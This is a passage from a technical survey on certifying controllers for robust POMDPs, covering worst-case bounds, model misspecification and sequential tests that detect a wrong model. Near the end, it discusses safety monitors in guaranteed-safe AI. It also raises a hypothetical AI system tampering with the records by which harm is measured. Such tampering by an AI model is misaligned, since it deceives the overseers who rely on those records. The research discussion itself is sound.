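5. It uses a linear program to pick a new POMDP within the ranges that is bad for this controller, and returns to the first step.

A new controller may not be better than the last one, so the algorithm keeps the best it has found. The linear program in the final step is also only a heuristic. For the valve, it would pick $x=0.1$, where the risk is 9%, although the risk is 25% at $x=0.5$. A poor choice of POMDP can slow the search, but the cost calculated in the fourth step is still a valid bound for the controller being evaluated.

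The researchers compared the two methods on four problems with up to about 13,000 states. In one, an aircraft must avoid a collision, and the pilot's responsiveness and the other aircraft's changes of direction have probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8. In the other three, an agent on a grid deals with adversaries, and each move has a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 of carrying the agent further than intended. The table shows worst-case expected costs for two of the problems, so lower is better.

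| Method | Aircraft | Evade (grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Cubuktepe and colleagues, 3 memory states | 116.03 | 37.97 |
| Cubuktepe and colleagues, 9 memory states | 116.58 | 39.78 |
| rFSCNet, up to 9 memory states (median of 20 runs) | 103.30 | 37.61 |
| Best possible if the agent could see the state | 94.24 | 31.19 |

No controller can guarantee a cost below the value in the last row, so the median aircraft controller is within 10% of the best possible guarantee. rFSCNet also did better on a second grid problem, Avoid. On the third, Intercept, the older method did best with three memory states. Intercept requires the agent to gather information, which QMDP handles badly because it assumes the state is about to become visible. The older method did worse with more memory, perhaps because the additional unknowns created more poor solutions where it could get stuck.

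Planning for the worst case didn't always help. On Evade, controllers trained on one fixed POMDP sometimes did better than rFSCNet's. On Avoid, training with every probability at the top of its range worked slightly better, but training at the bottom of the range or on random POMDPs worked very badly. An engineer wouldn't know in advance which fixed model to use.

The two solvers' costs in the table are proved bounds for particular controllers, but the evidence that rFSCNet finds better controllers comes only from these four problems. The researchers chose the probability ranges instead of estimating them from data, so the bounds have no confidence level. The bounds are on expected cost rather than risk, but the robust Markov chain can be used to bound risk in the same way.

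### Robust POMDPs as games

In 2023, Badings and colleagues knew of no results on how hard it is to find plans for robust POMDPs. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) provides many such results by proving that a robust POMDP is equivalent to a game between two players who may both have limited information. The equivalence covers ω-regular objectives, a broad class of requirements on infinite runs that includes avoiding harm forever, reaching a target, and visiting a place infinitely often.

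A robust POMDP becomes a game when nature is given a turn after each of the agent's actions. Nature's possible moves are the corners of the set of allowed probabilities. Nature can produce any other probabilities in the set by choosing between corners at random. In the one-step example, choosing between the corners (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) with equal probability gives (0.65, 0.15, 0.2).

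The other direction is harder to prove. In a game, the opponent may observe something between the agent's action and its own move, but in a robust POMDP, nature chooses immediately after the agent acts. Latha and colleagues solve this by adding an extra state before each of the opponent's turns. When the process reaches this state, nature receives the missing observation, and the agent has only one useful action.

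Results about games therefore apply to robust POMDPs. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a suitable plan exists when there is no limit on its memory.

| Requirement | State visible | State hidden, avoiding harm | State hidden, reaching a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met on every possible run | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Met with probability 1 | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open |
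| Met with probability as close to 1 as desired | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete | Undecidable |
| Met with at least a given probability | NP ∩ co-NP | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Whether some plan can keep risk within a 5% limit (the last row) is undecidable when the state is hidden, as it already is for ordinary POMDPs. However, an algorithm can decide whether some plan avoids harm with probability 1, even if nature can change the probabilities at every step.

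These running times apply when the input lists every corner. In the example from Bahmani and colleagues, the ranges for the 21 next states take only 42 numbers, but the list would contain 3.9 million corners, so a linear-time algorithm can still take very long.

The equivalence also qualifies the earlier claim by Badings and colleagues that the best worst-case plan for reaching a target can be found in polynomial time when the state is visible and the uncertainty sets are convex and independent. With no limit on the horizon, a polynomial-time algorithm for this task would also solve an important class of stochastic games, for which no such algorithm is known. This problem doesn't arise when checking a given controller, because only one player then has choices.

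### Ranges that include zero

For some requirements, the guarantee depends mainly on whether a range includes zero. The robot that keeps retrying is certain to succeed eventually if each attempt has a success probability of at least 0.01, but if the range starts at 0, nature can choose zero every time.

Bahmani and colleagues study this for interval Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the agent can see the state and each transition probability has a range. They call a model *stable* if every transition is either impossible or has a lower limit above zero. In a stable model, a possible transition may be rare, but it stays possible whichever probabilities are chosen from the ranges.

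For stable models, the solver can solve the problem in two steps. It first finds the states from which the agent can meet the requirement with probability 1. This depends only on which transitions are possible, so the solver can ignore the ranges and use methods for ordinary MDPs. It then finds the highest probability with which the agent can guarantee reaching one of those states.

In an unstable model, the two-part method can give the wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to visit certain states infinitely often. Action $b$ leads to a state from which success is certain with probability 1/3, and to failure otherwise. Action $a$ is better, but nature can send the agent back to where it started. If nature does this forever, the agent still meets the requirement, because its starting state is one of those it has to keep visiting. By always choosing $a$, the agent guarantees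 success with probability 2/3. But it can guarantee reaching a state from which success is certain with probability at most 1/3, so the two-part method would give half the correct value.

A solver therefore has to treat an unstable model as a game, which affects how it represents the requirement. Solvers usually translate a requirement such as "return to base infinitely often" into an automaton that reads the run and accepts it if the requirement holds. Automata that are allowed to guess are often much smaller, but their guesses must not depend on the future. Bahmani and colleagues prove that automata whose guesses work for every ordinary MDP also work for every stable interval model, but unstable models need automata whose guesses work against an opponent.

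A simple limit on the probability of reaching harm doesn't raise this difficulty. Schnitzer and colleagues note that, for such limits, the step-by-step calculation directly handles ranges that include zero. Nature can still remove a transition, but the calculation already accounts for this.

Data alone can't show that a model is stable. Bahmani and colleagues argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, since every transition in the data gets a positive probability. But the data may be missing a rare and dangerous transition. After 1,000 trials without a crash, the Clopper–Pearson range is 0 to 0.0053, which makes the model unstable. To make it stable, the engineer has to know whether a crash is possible. Many methods assume the engineer knows this. For example, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) verifies systems of several agents, with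 nature as an additional player, and requires a lower limit above zero for every possible transition. The state is visible, as in interval MDPs.

Bahmani and colleagues give two algorithms for stable models. The first approximates the guaranteed probability of success from below, so its estimate is always a valid guarantee. To decide when to stop, it also tracks a higher number, which it lowers slightly at each step so that the two eventually meet. The estimate can be as close to the true value as the user wants.

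The second algorithm fixes nature's probabilities, finds the agent's best plan against them by linear programming, and then updates the probabilities to make that plan's results worse. The researchers prove that it finds the exact answer. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but the program uses rounded numbers, and they found that rounding could make it cycle between almost identical solutions. They changed the stopping rule to prevent this.

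Both algorithms were tested on models of a drone and a space shuttle, after every model was confirmed to be stable. The largest model had 2,430 states and 14.9 million transitions. In an example with 1,600 states, the second algorithm settled after about five rounds. The experiments show that the algorithms can handle models of this size, but the tests did not include unstable models.

### Learning probabilities that share a cause

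Using a separate range for each probability leaves out what the engineer knows about how the probabilities are related. In the tiger problem with ten fluents, the same listening accuracy might apply in all 512 worlds where the tiger is on the left. With 1,000 trials in each world and separate ranges, Hoeffding's inequality gives ranges that extend about 0.076 on either side of the estimates at 99% confidence. If the engineer knows that the accuracy is the same in all these worlds, all 512,000 trials can be used to estimate it, and the range extends about 0.0023 on either side.

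Pooling data in this way was already standard for probabilities that are equal. Schnitzer and colleagues extend it to probabilities that depend on the same unknown quantities through different formulas. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two satellite channels with reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The probability of successful communication at each position is $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where the weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known and depend on the position.

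Suppose the probability is $\theta_1$ at position A, $\theta_2$ at position B, and the average of the two at position C. Data from A puts $\theta_1$ between 0.7 and 0.9, and data from B puts $\theta_2$ between 0.5 and 0.7. The probability at C must then be between 0.6 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there. Data from C can also narrow the ranges for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If it puts the average at 0.75 or more, $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ must be at least 1.5, so $\theta_1$ is at least 0.8 and $\theta_2$ is at least 0.6.

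Together, these constraints define a region of possible values for the reliabilities. If the formulas are correct, the region contains the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. Sometimes no values satisfy all the constraints, which is evidence that the formulas are wrong, because this happens with probability at most $\delta$ if they are correct.

Finding the best plan for the exact region is NP-hard in general, because nature has to use the same reliabilities everywhere. The researchers therefore enlarge the region to make the calculation easier. In the tightest version, nature may choose different reliabilities for each combination of state and action. A faster version uses the range from each formula's lowest to highest value over the region. Both versions include every model that the exact region allows, so any guarantee computed from them also holds for the exact region.

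In the experiments, the researchers simulated 100,000 runs of each system and built the ranges at 99.9% confidence. They calculated the lowest and highest values that the ranges allowed for the best plan for the true model. The table compares the faster version with ranges that use pooling alone.

| Problem | Measure | Pooling alone | With shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 5,463 states | Probability of success | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
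| Mars rover, 191,868 states | Probability of success | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Betting game, 13,500 states | Expected reward | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 |

For the rover, pooling alone gave no guarantee from the same data. The new method guaranteed a success probability of 48.8% and took 115 seconds instead of 92. The tightest version did slightly better for the aircraft, at 0.725 to 0.761, but it took about eight times as long as the faster version and didn't finish within two hours for the rover.

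A third version, which uses one range for each parameter, was sometimes worse than pooling alone. In a problem called Engagement, it gave a range of 16.6 to 5,422 for the expected reward, while pooling alone gave 38.4 to 49.3.

These comparisons used a plan that an engineer wouldn't know, because finding it requires the true model. In a second experiment, the system learned its plan while it collected data, and the tightest version needed up to about ten times fewer runs than pooling alone to reach the same guarantee.

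The agent can see the state in all of these problems, and the researchers don't apply the method to POMDPs. But the faster version produces ordinary ranges for transition probabilities, which the robust Markov chain requires. An engineer who can collect the data while the state is visible could therefore also use the tighter ranges to certify a controller that later runs without access to the state.

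## What does a certificate say when the true environment lies outside the model class?

A certificate covers every completion of the description. If the true environment isn't one of them, the proof implies nothing about the risk there. Suppose a description of the tiger problem puts the accuracy of listening between 0.82 and 0.90. The controller that waits for a lead of two has a worst-case risk of 4.6% at the first door, so it has a certificate for a 5% bound. The risk is 15.5% if the true accuracy is 0.70, and 0.3% if it is 0.95. The bound holds at 0.95, but the certificate alone doesn't prove this. The engineer also has to know that the risk falls as the accuracy rises.

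More data doesn't necessarily help when the true environment lies outside the model class. Badings and colleagues describe uncertainty about a model as reducible with data, assuming that the set of models contains the true one. An engineer's 99% confidence in a range depends on similar assumptions. It allows for an unlucky sample, but not for a missing state or tests under the wrong conditions.

### How an environment can fall outside the class

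The simplest error is a probability outside its stated range. For example, a keeper may have measured the accuracy of listening on quiet nights, while the agent has to listen in the rain. Further tests on quiet nights would narrow the range without bringing it closer to the accuracy in the rain.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in a similar way in 1996, although its engineers had relied on ordinary analysis rather than a formal proof. According to the inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions, the rocket's navigation software came from Ariane 4 and converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format without protection against overflow. The number always fitted on Ariane 4's trajectory, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number overflowed and the rocket broke up less than a minute after launch.

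A description can also lack a feature that matters. In SDL, no completion can represent a feature that has no fluent. Suppose the agent's microphone is worn in a third of all runs. Its accuracy is 0.65 when it is worn and 0.95 when it isn't. A keeper who tests it over many runs measures an average accuracy of 0.85, well inside the certified range. But the risk at the first door is

$$\frac23\cdot\frac{0.05^2}{0.95^2+0.05^2}+\frac13\cdot\frac{0.35^2}{0.65^2+0.35^2}\approx 0.077,$$

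which is above the 5% bound. The errors cluster in the runs with a worn microphone, so two wrong readings in a row are more common than the model predicts.

A security proof for WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, didn't rule out an attack because its model left out the step in which a device installs the encryption key. The proof showed that the exchange of messages that sets up the key keeps it secret. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), by Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, showed that an attacker could resend one of these messages and make a device install the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which let the attacker decrypt some of the traffic even though the key stayed secret, as the proof guaranteed.

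In a POMDP, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, but real effects can depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the building echoes, so that each reading after the first repeats the previous one with probability 0.5 and is otherwise a fresh reading with accuracy 0.85. Any single reading is still correct 85% of the time, but the risk at the first door rises to 11.4%. Allowing the accuracy to change at every step within the certified range wouldn't cover this case, because after a wrong reading the next one is correct only 42.5% of the time. The engineer can fix this by adding the last reading to the state. This is harder for an effect such as wear, which may depend on thousands of earlier steps.

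Failure can also occur when the robot makes an observation that has probability zero in the model. Suppose a cable comes loose while the oil-can robot is weighing the can, and the robot observes *Nil*, which is impossible in its model. The robot then cannot update its belief. The SDL bound for all readings covers only those that are possible in the model, so the certificate does not cover *Nil*, and a conditional plan may have no branch for it.

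In the SDL of Rens and colleagues, every statement about the belief after such an observation is false, but the logic of Liu and Lakemeyer gives the opposite result. There, the robot's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, and an observation removes every distribution that gave it probability zero. A statement about belief is true if it holds in every distribution that remains. If none remain, every such statement is true, including both "the robot is certain it has reached the coffee" and "the robot is certain it hasn't reached the coffee."

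This could happen to the coffee robot if an engineer added a second reading as a precaution. Suppose the robot is one unit short of the coffee and gets a false positive. It believes its sensor is perfect, so it is now certain it has arrived. With probability 0.9, the second reading is negative, a result the robot's model treats as impossible. A negative reading reveals the error, but the model gives the robot no way to correct its belief.

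An inconsistent description is the extreme case. It has no completions, so every environment is outside its class and every risk bound follows from it, as with the printed *Nil* rule. A consistency check finds this error, but it can miss a contradiction that affects only part of a description. Suppose a description lists three types of sensor, A, B and C. For type B, one law from a data sheet puts the accuracy at 0.85 or more, and another based on a test puts it at 0.80 or less. The description is still consistent because types A and C have completions, but a certificate then covers only those two types, with no warning that type B has been dropped. To avoid this, an engineer has to check each alternative separately.

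People have rarely used certified POMDP plans outside research, so evidence about how often proofs fail for such reasons comes from other kinds of verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The causes were false assumptions about what the proofs relied on, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The study can't give a failure rate for POMDP certificates, but it shows that wrong assumptions are a practical problem even in carefully verified systems.

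### How far small errors can shift the risk

If the model is only slightly wrong, a certificate still limits the true risk. Let $M^*$ be the true environment and $M$ a completion with the same states, actions, observations and initial belief. Let

$$K(s',o\mid s,a)=T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)$$

be the joint probability in $M$ of the next state and observation, and let $K^*$ be the same for $M^*$. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose that this distance between $K$ and $K^*$ is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. Then for any plan $\pi$ and any event $A$ that depends only on the first $k$ steps,

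$$\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{M^*}(A\mid\pi)-\Pr\nolimits_{M}(A\mid\pi)\bigr|\le k\varepsilon.$$

The proof replaces the model with the true environment one step at a time. Let $H_i$ be an environment that follows $M^*$ for the first $i$ steps and $M$ after that. Over $k$ steps, $H_0$ is the same as $M$ and $H_k$ is the same as $M^*$.

The environments $H_{i-1}$ and $H_i$ differ only at step $i$. Before that step, each history $h$ of states, actions and observations has the same probability in both. After it, both follow $M$. The probability of $A$ given $h$ and the outcome of step $i$ is therefore also the same in both, and we can call it $g(h,s',o)$. If $s$ is the last state in $h$ and $a$ is the action that the plan takes next, then

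$$\Pr\nolimits_{H_i}(A)-\Pr\nolimits_{H_{i-1}}(A)=\sum_h \Pr(h)\sum_{s',o}\bigl(K^*(s',o\mid s,a)-K(s',o\mid s,a)\bigr)\,g(h,s',o).$$

Since $g$ is between 0 and 1, the inner sum is largest when $g$ is 1 for the outcomes that are more likely under $K^*$ and 0 for the others. The sum is then the difference between the probabilities that $K^*$ and $K$ give to one set of outcomes, which is at most $\varepsilon$. The average over histories is also at most $\varepsilon$, and the same argument bounds the difference in the other direction. Getting from $M$ to $M^*$ takes $k$ replacements, so the total difference is at most $k\varepsilon$.

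*Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) proves this bound in the same way for the case where the transition model is wrong but the sensor model is correct. (It defines total variation as twice the quantity used here.) If transition probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and observation probabilities by at most $\varepsilon_2$, the joint distribution is off by at most $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. An error in the initial belief adds its distance once.

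Suppose a plan has a certified risk of 1% over 50 steps, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.002. The true risk may then be as high as 1% + 50 × 0.2% = 11%, and it can come close to this figure. For example, if the crash probability per step is about 0.02% in the model but 0.22% in the true environment, the risk over 50 steps is 1.0% in the model and 10.4% in the true environment.

To guarantee a true risk of at most 5% in this example, the engineer would have to know that $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.0008. Estimating even one probability this precisely with 99% confidence takes over four million trials, by Hoeffding's inequality. After 500 steps, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.002 gives no guarantee, because $k\varepsilon$ has reached 1.

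The value of $\varepsilon$ also has to hold in every state of the true environment, including states that differ only in features the model leaves out. The microphone's average accuracy is exactly the model's 0.85, but its accuracy is off by 0.20 when it is worn, so the bound is useless after five readings.

For plans that run forever, Kara and Yüksel give a similar bound on discounted cost. With a discount factor of 0.95, costs between 0 and 1 per step, and transition probabilities off by at most 0.002, the best plan for the wrong model has a discounted cost at most 3.04 higher than the best plan for the true one. The total discounted cost can't exceed 20, so the bound is informative but loose.

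### When a model that is almost right still misleads

Total variation is a strict measure when the state is continuous, such as a position. If a robot moves to exactly 1 m in the model and exactly 1.001 m in reality, the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, because no outcome is possible in both. A model estimated from data often approaches the true one only in a weaker sense called *weak convergence*, in which the average of any bounded, continuous function of the next state approaches its true value.

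Kara and Yüksel show that even when a sequence of models converges weakly to the true one, the lowest cost in each model may not approach the lowest true cost. The plans designed for these models may also fail to come close to the lowest cost in the true environment.

In one example, an agent has to guess a hidden number, and its cost is the square of its error. Its observations carry no information about the number. In the true environment, the number starts at 1 and jumps at random to 1 or −1 at every step. In the $n$th model, the first jump ends at a distance of $1/n$ from 1 or −1, and the number then moves to 0 and stays there. After the start, the best guess is always 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the true cost is 9. As $n$ grows, the error in the model's first jump shrinks to zero, but the cost in the model approaches 0.9. The gap remains because the true environment behaves one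 way at exactly 1 and −1 and another way everywhere else.

The answer to both questions is yes if the environment is smoother. In the true environment and in the models, small changes in the state or action must change the distribution of the next state only slightly, and the models must approach the true environment even when the state and action vary slightly along the way. The cost function must be bounded and continuous, and the set of actions must be closed and bounded. The distribution of sensor readings must also change continuously with the state, as measured by total variation. A sensor with smooth random noise meets this last condition, but a perfect sensor doesn't, because two different states never give the same reading, however close they are.

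A plan can fail when the agent sees the state exactly, even if the other conditions hold. In another of Kara and Yüksel's examples, the state starts at 0. In the true environment, it moves to 1 and stays there. In the model, the plan keeps the state just below 1, so the state never enters a narrow band around 1. The plan is therefore optimal in the model whatever action it chooses inside that band, and in the example it chooses one with a cost of 3. In the true environment, the plan incurs this cost at every step after the first, while the best plan incurs no cost.

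To rule this out, Kara and Yüksel require the plan to be optimal from every starting state, including those in the band. Similarly, a risk certificate for one initial belief does not limit what a plan does in situations that no completion can reach, so the plan may act arbitrarily if the true environment leads to one of them.

Searching for the best plan can also make a model's errors matter more. In a third example, the agent chooses a number $u$ between 0 and 1. In the $n$th model, the next state is spread evenly between $u^n$ and $1+u^n$. In the true environment, it is spread evenly between 0 and 1 unless $u$ is 1. For any fixed $u$ below 1, $u^n$ approaches 0 as $n$ grows, so the model becomes accurate even in total variation. But the plan with the lowest cost in the model uses $u=e^{-1/n}$, for which $u^n$ is always about 0.37. This plan costs 1.1 per step in the model and about 1.42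 in the true environment. No other plan does better in the true environment, but the calculated cost is wrong for every $n$. An engineer who checked the model at a few fixed values of $u$ might never notice the error.

Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, found the same pattern for wrong initial beliefs. Under mild conditions, the lowest expected cost changes continuously as the prior approaches the true one in total variation, but in general not when the prior converges only weakly. The two kinds of convergence are equivalent when there are finitely many states and actions, as in SDL and most robust POMDP solvers, but the difference matters for engineers who build a finite model of a robot that moves through continuous space.

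### Wrong beliefs

Even when an agent acts on beliefs it updated with a wrong model, its actions depend only on what it has done and observed, so the $k\varepsilon$ bound still applies to the risk of the whole run. The bound doesn't limit the error in the beliefs, which can be much larger.

A single positive reading makes the coffee robot certain that it has arrived, but its real sensor gives such a reading with probability 0.8 at the coffee and 0.1 one unit away. Suppose these two positions are equally likely before the reading. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is in the wrong place after a positive reading is

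$$\frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}=\frac19,$$

or about 11%. A query about the robot's belief would put this risk at zero.

The error is larger in Liu and Lakemeyer's own example. When the robot takes its first reading, it believes it is twice as likely to be one unit short of the coffee as at the coffee. With the correct sensor model, the chance of error after a positive reading would be 20%. But the robot is also wrong about where it started. Its true starting position is 0 or less, so it can't have reached the coffee after one move, and a positive reading at that point is always false.

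A small error in the sensor model can cause a large error in belief if the observation is rare. Suppose a drone is looking for its landing pad, and each spot it checks has a 1% chance of being the pad. Its detector responds to the pad with probability 0.9. In the model, the detector gives a false alarm at other spots with probability 0.001, but the true probability is 0.003.

| | In the model | In reality |
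|---|---|---|
| Probability of a false alarm at a spot that isn't the pad | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Probability that the spot is the pad after the detector responds | 90.1% | 75.2% |
| Probability of landing in the wrong place if the drone trusts the response | 9.9% | 24.8% |

The sensor model is off by only 0.002, but the belief is off by about 15 percentage points. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, which is about 1% here, so it magnifies the error. A bound on belief after each observation is therefore more sensitive to a wrong model than a bound on the risk before execution.

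Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, study when such errors fade. In their model, the controller uses wrong transition and observation probabilities both to choose its plan and to update its beliefs. Let $d_t$ be the expected distance between its belief and the correct one at step $t$, and let $e$ limit the error that a single wrong update adds. They prove that

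$$d_{t+1}\le c\,d_t+e,\qquad\text{with}\qquad c=(1-\delta_T)(3-2\delta_O).$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and $\delta_O$ is the smallest overlap between the sensor's distributions in any two states. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no outcome in common. If $c$ is below 1, old errors shrink at each step, and the long-run average error is at most $e/(1-c)$.

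For example, suppose a door is either open or closed, and at each step it stays as it is with probability 0.7. A sensor reports the door's position correctly with probability 0.7. Both overlaps are then 0.6, and $c$ is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. If the robot's figure for the sensor's accuracy is off by 0.002, each update adds an error of at most 0.006. Over a long run, the average error in the robot's belief is therefore at most 0.006/0.28, or about 2 percentage points. The error after a rare observation can still be much larger, as in the drone example.

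Demirci and colleagues use this result to bound how much worse the controller performs than the best plan for the true environment. Their condition on $c$ makes sense for a door that keeps changing, because old information soon becomes irrelevant. But while the agent listens, the tiger never moves, so $\delta_T$ is 0. With a sensor of accuracy 0.85, $c$ is 2.4, and the inequality gives no useful bound. The same is true of any hidden fact that stays fixed for the whole run, such as which type of sensor the manufacturer fitted.

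### More data can make a wrong belief stronger

The statistician Robert Berk studied the case of a fixed unknown in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions When the Model Is Incorrect* (1966). Suppose that an agent has several candidate models, none of them correct, and updates its belief about them using independent observations. Berk proved that, under general conditions, its belief concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth. For an event with true probability $q$, the distance to a candidate $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

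$$D(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The closest candidate may still be far from the truth, but the agent becomes more and more certain of it.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a hall many times, with the same unknown probability of a dangerous skid each time. The description lists two candidates, 1% for a dry floor and 20% for a wet one, and the robot initially considers them equally likely. The floor is actually slightly damp, and the true probability is 5%. The divergence is about 0.041 for the 1% candidate and 0.094 for the 20% one, so the robot's belief will concentrate on 1%.

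In 200 crossings, the robot should expect ten skids. If it sees exactly ten, the odds in favor of the 1% candidate are

$$\left(\frac{0.01}{0.20}\right)^{10}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.80}\right)^{190}\approx 37{,}000\ \text{to}\ 1.$$

The robot is now almost certain that the probability is 1%, although it has seen five times as many skids as that candidate predicts. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other, and ten skids in 200 crossings would be even less likely if the probability were 20%. The robot calculates a 9.6% chance of at least one skid in the next ten crossings, but the true chance is 40%.

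The robot could also err in the other direction for a while. Each additional skid divides the odds in favor of the 1% candidate by about 25, so 14 or more skids in 200 crossings would favor the 20% candidate. This happens in about 13% of cases and makes the robot too cautious. But as it collects more data, its belief will almost surely settle on 1%, as it would for any true skid probability below about 6.6%.

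A worst-case certificate for both candidates doesn't depend on these odds. If a plan's risk rises with the probability of a skid and stays within its bound at 20%, it also stays within the bound at 5%, even though 5% isn't one of the candidates. The protection disappears if the robot is allowed to discard candidates that seem very unlikely. With a cutoff of 1,000 to 1, it would typically discard the 20% candidate after about 130 crossings and then plan for a skid probability of 1%.

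## Can a wrong model class be detected, or its damage limited?

Bayes' rule only compares the candidates in a model class with one another, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. An engineer can test for this separately by checking the whole class against the agent's observations while the plan runs. If the observations would be very unlikely under every candidate, the agent abandons the plan.

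### Testing the class while the plan runs

Suppose the delivery robot's certificate assumes a skid probability of at most 1% per crossing, but the true probability is 5%. To test the assumption, the engineer chooses an alternative, here 5%, and keeps a score that starts at 1. After each crossing, they multiply the score by the outcome's probability at 5% divided by its probability at 1%. A skid multiplies the score by 5, and a safe crossing multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, about 0.96. The robot stops when the score reaches 100.

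This is a sequential test, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The engineer can check the score after every crossing instead of fixing the number of crossings in advance. The average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1 if the skid probability is 1%, and less than 1 if the probability is lower. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The robot therefore has at most a 1% chance of stopping because of a false alarm.

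If the true probability is 5%, the logarithm of the score rises by about 0.0413 per crossing on average, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between 5% and 1%. The average number of crossings before the robot stops is about

$$\frac{\ln 100}{D(0.05\,\|\,0.01)}\approx\frac{4.605}{0.0413}\approx 111.$$

In 111 crossings, the robot would skid five or six times on average. The exact averages are somewhat higher because the last skid usually takes the score past 100. The test can't stop the robot before its third skid, since two skids multiply the score by only 25. If a single skid would destroy the robot, the test can protect only the other robots in a fleet.

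Monitoring harmless warning signs can reveal a wrong model after fewer dangerous failures. Suppose the model predicts that the robot's wheels slip harmlessly in 10% of crossings, but on the real floor they slip in 30%. A test based on these slips takes about 30 crossings on average, and the robot should expect one or two dangerous skids in that time. This works only if the fault that causes the skids also changes how often the wheels slip.

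For a model class with many completions, the engineer can divide by the probability under whichever completion explains the observations best. If $Q$ is the alternative, the score after $t$ steps is

$$\frac{Q(o_1,\dots,o_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)}{\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\Pr_M(o_1,\dots,o_t\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)}.$$

If the true environment is in the class, the denominator is at least as large as the true probability of the observations, so Ville's bound still holds. It also holds if the engineer replaces the maximum with an upper bound that is easier to compute, although detection then takes longer. An observation that is impossible in every completion makes the denominator zero, so the agent should stop at once. The oil-can robot could stop for this reason when its loose cable produces a *Nil* reading.

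If the true skid probability is 2%, twice what the certificate allows, a score based on an alternative of 5% tends to fall, so the test will probably never reject the class. The engineer can instead keep a score for each of ten alternatives and use the average, which still satisfies Ville's bound. In the worst case, this raises the average number of crossings needed to detect a 5% skid probability from about 111 to about 167.

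A long period of normal operation can also delay detection. If the skid probability is 1% for the first 500 crossings and then rises to 5%, the score will typically have fallen to about four millionths, and the robot will need about 410 more crossings to reach 100. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed resetting the score to its starting value whenever it falls below that value. This removes most of the delay but makes an eventual false alarm certain. With a threshold of 100, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 100 crossings.

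Stopping also has to be safe, which it isn't for a car on a motorway. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving system whose monitors check its model's assumptions and switch to a backup system if an assumption fails. The backup has fewer safety requirements to meet, and its model makes weaker assumptions about the environment. The engineer therefore needs a second certificate for the backup, and that certificate can also be wrong. The monitoring algorithm of Jones and colleagues can't replace these checks, because it assumes the POMDP is correct when it calculates whether harm occurred.

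### Models that no observation can separate

Observations can't reveal some model errors. Suppose an installer may have swapped the wires of the tiger sensor, which would change its accuracy from 0.85 to 0.15, and the agent listens without opening a door. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, both wirings give every sequence of readings the same probability, so even a thousand readings leave the odds between them unchanged.

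Listening can reveal other faults. Two readings agree 74.5% of the time if the accuracy is 0.85, but only 58% of the time if it is 0.70. A sequential test can detect this difference after about 72 pairs of readings on average, without any risk from the tiger. To detect swapped wires, however, the agent has to find out where the tiger is, for example by opening a door.

For some kinds of harm, no action helps the agent detect that its model is wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot may spread an invisible contaminant from room to room. In one model it contaminates 0.1% of the rooms it visits, and in an otherwise identical model it contaminates 10%. Nothing the robot can observe depends on the contaminant, so both models assign the same probability to every sequence of observations, whatever the robot does. Any test based on those observations therefore rejects the first model equally often whichever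 model is true. If the test has at most a 1% chance of rejecting the first model when that model is true, it also has at most a 1% chance of rejecting the first model when the second is true.

More data from the existing sensors can't help, but the engineer can include both models in the class and certify the plan for the worse one, or add a new observation, such as a laboratory swab from one room in fifty.

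Records of harm may not show which theory of harm is correct. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when someone records it. While the records are accurate, both theories make the same predictions, so the data don't change the odds between them. If the recording process fails, the evidence favors the theory about records, because the data are the records themselves. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories under consideration. An AI system that does this could avoid tampering with the records in the first place, provided the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harm.

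### Measuring how much error a plan can tolerate

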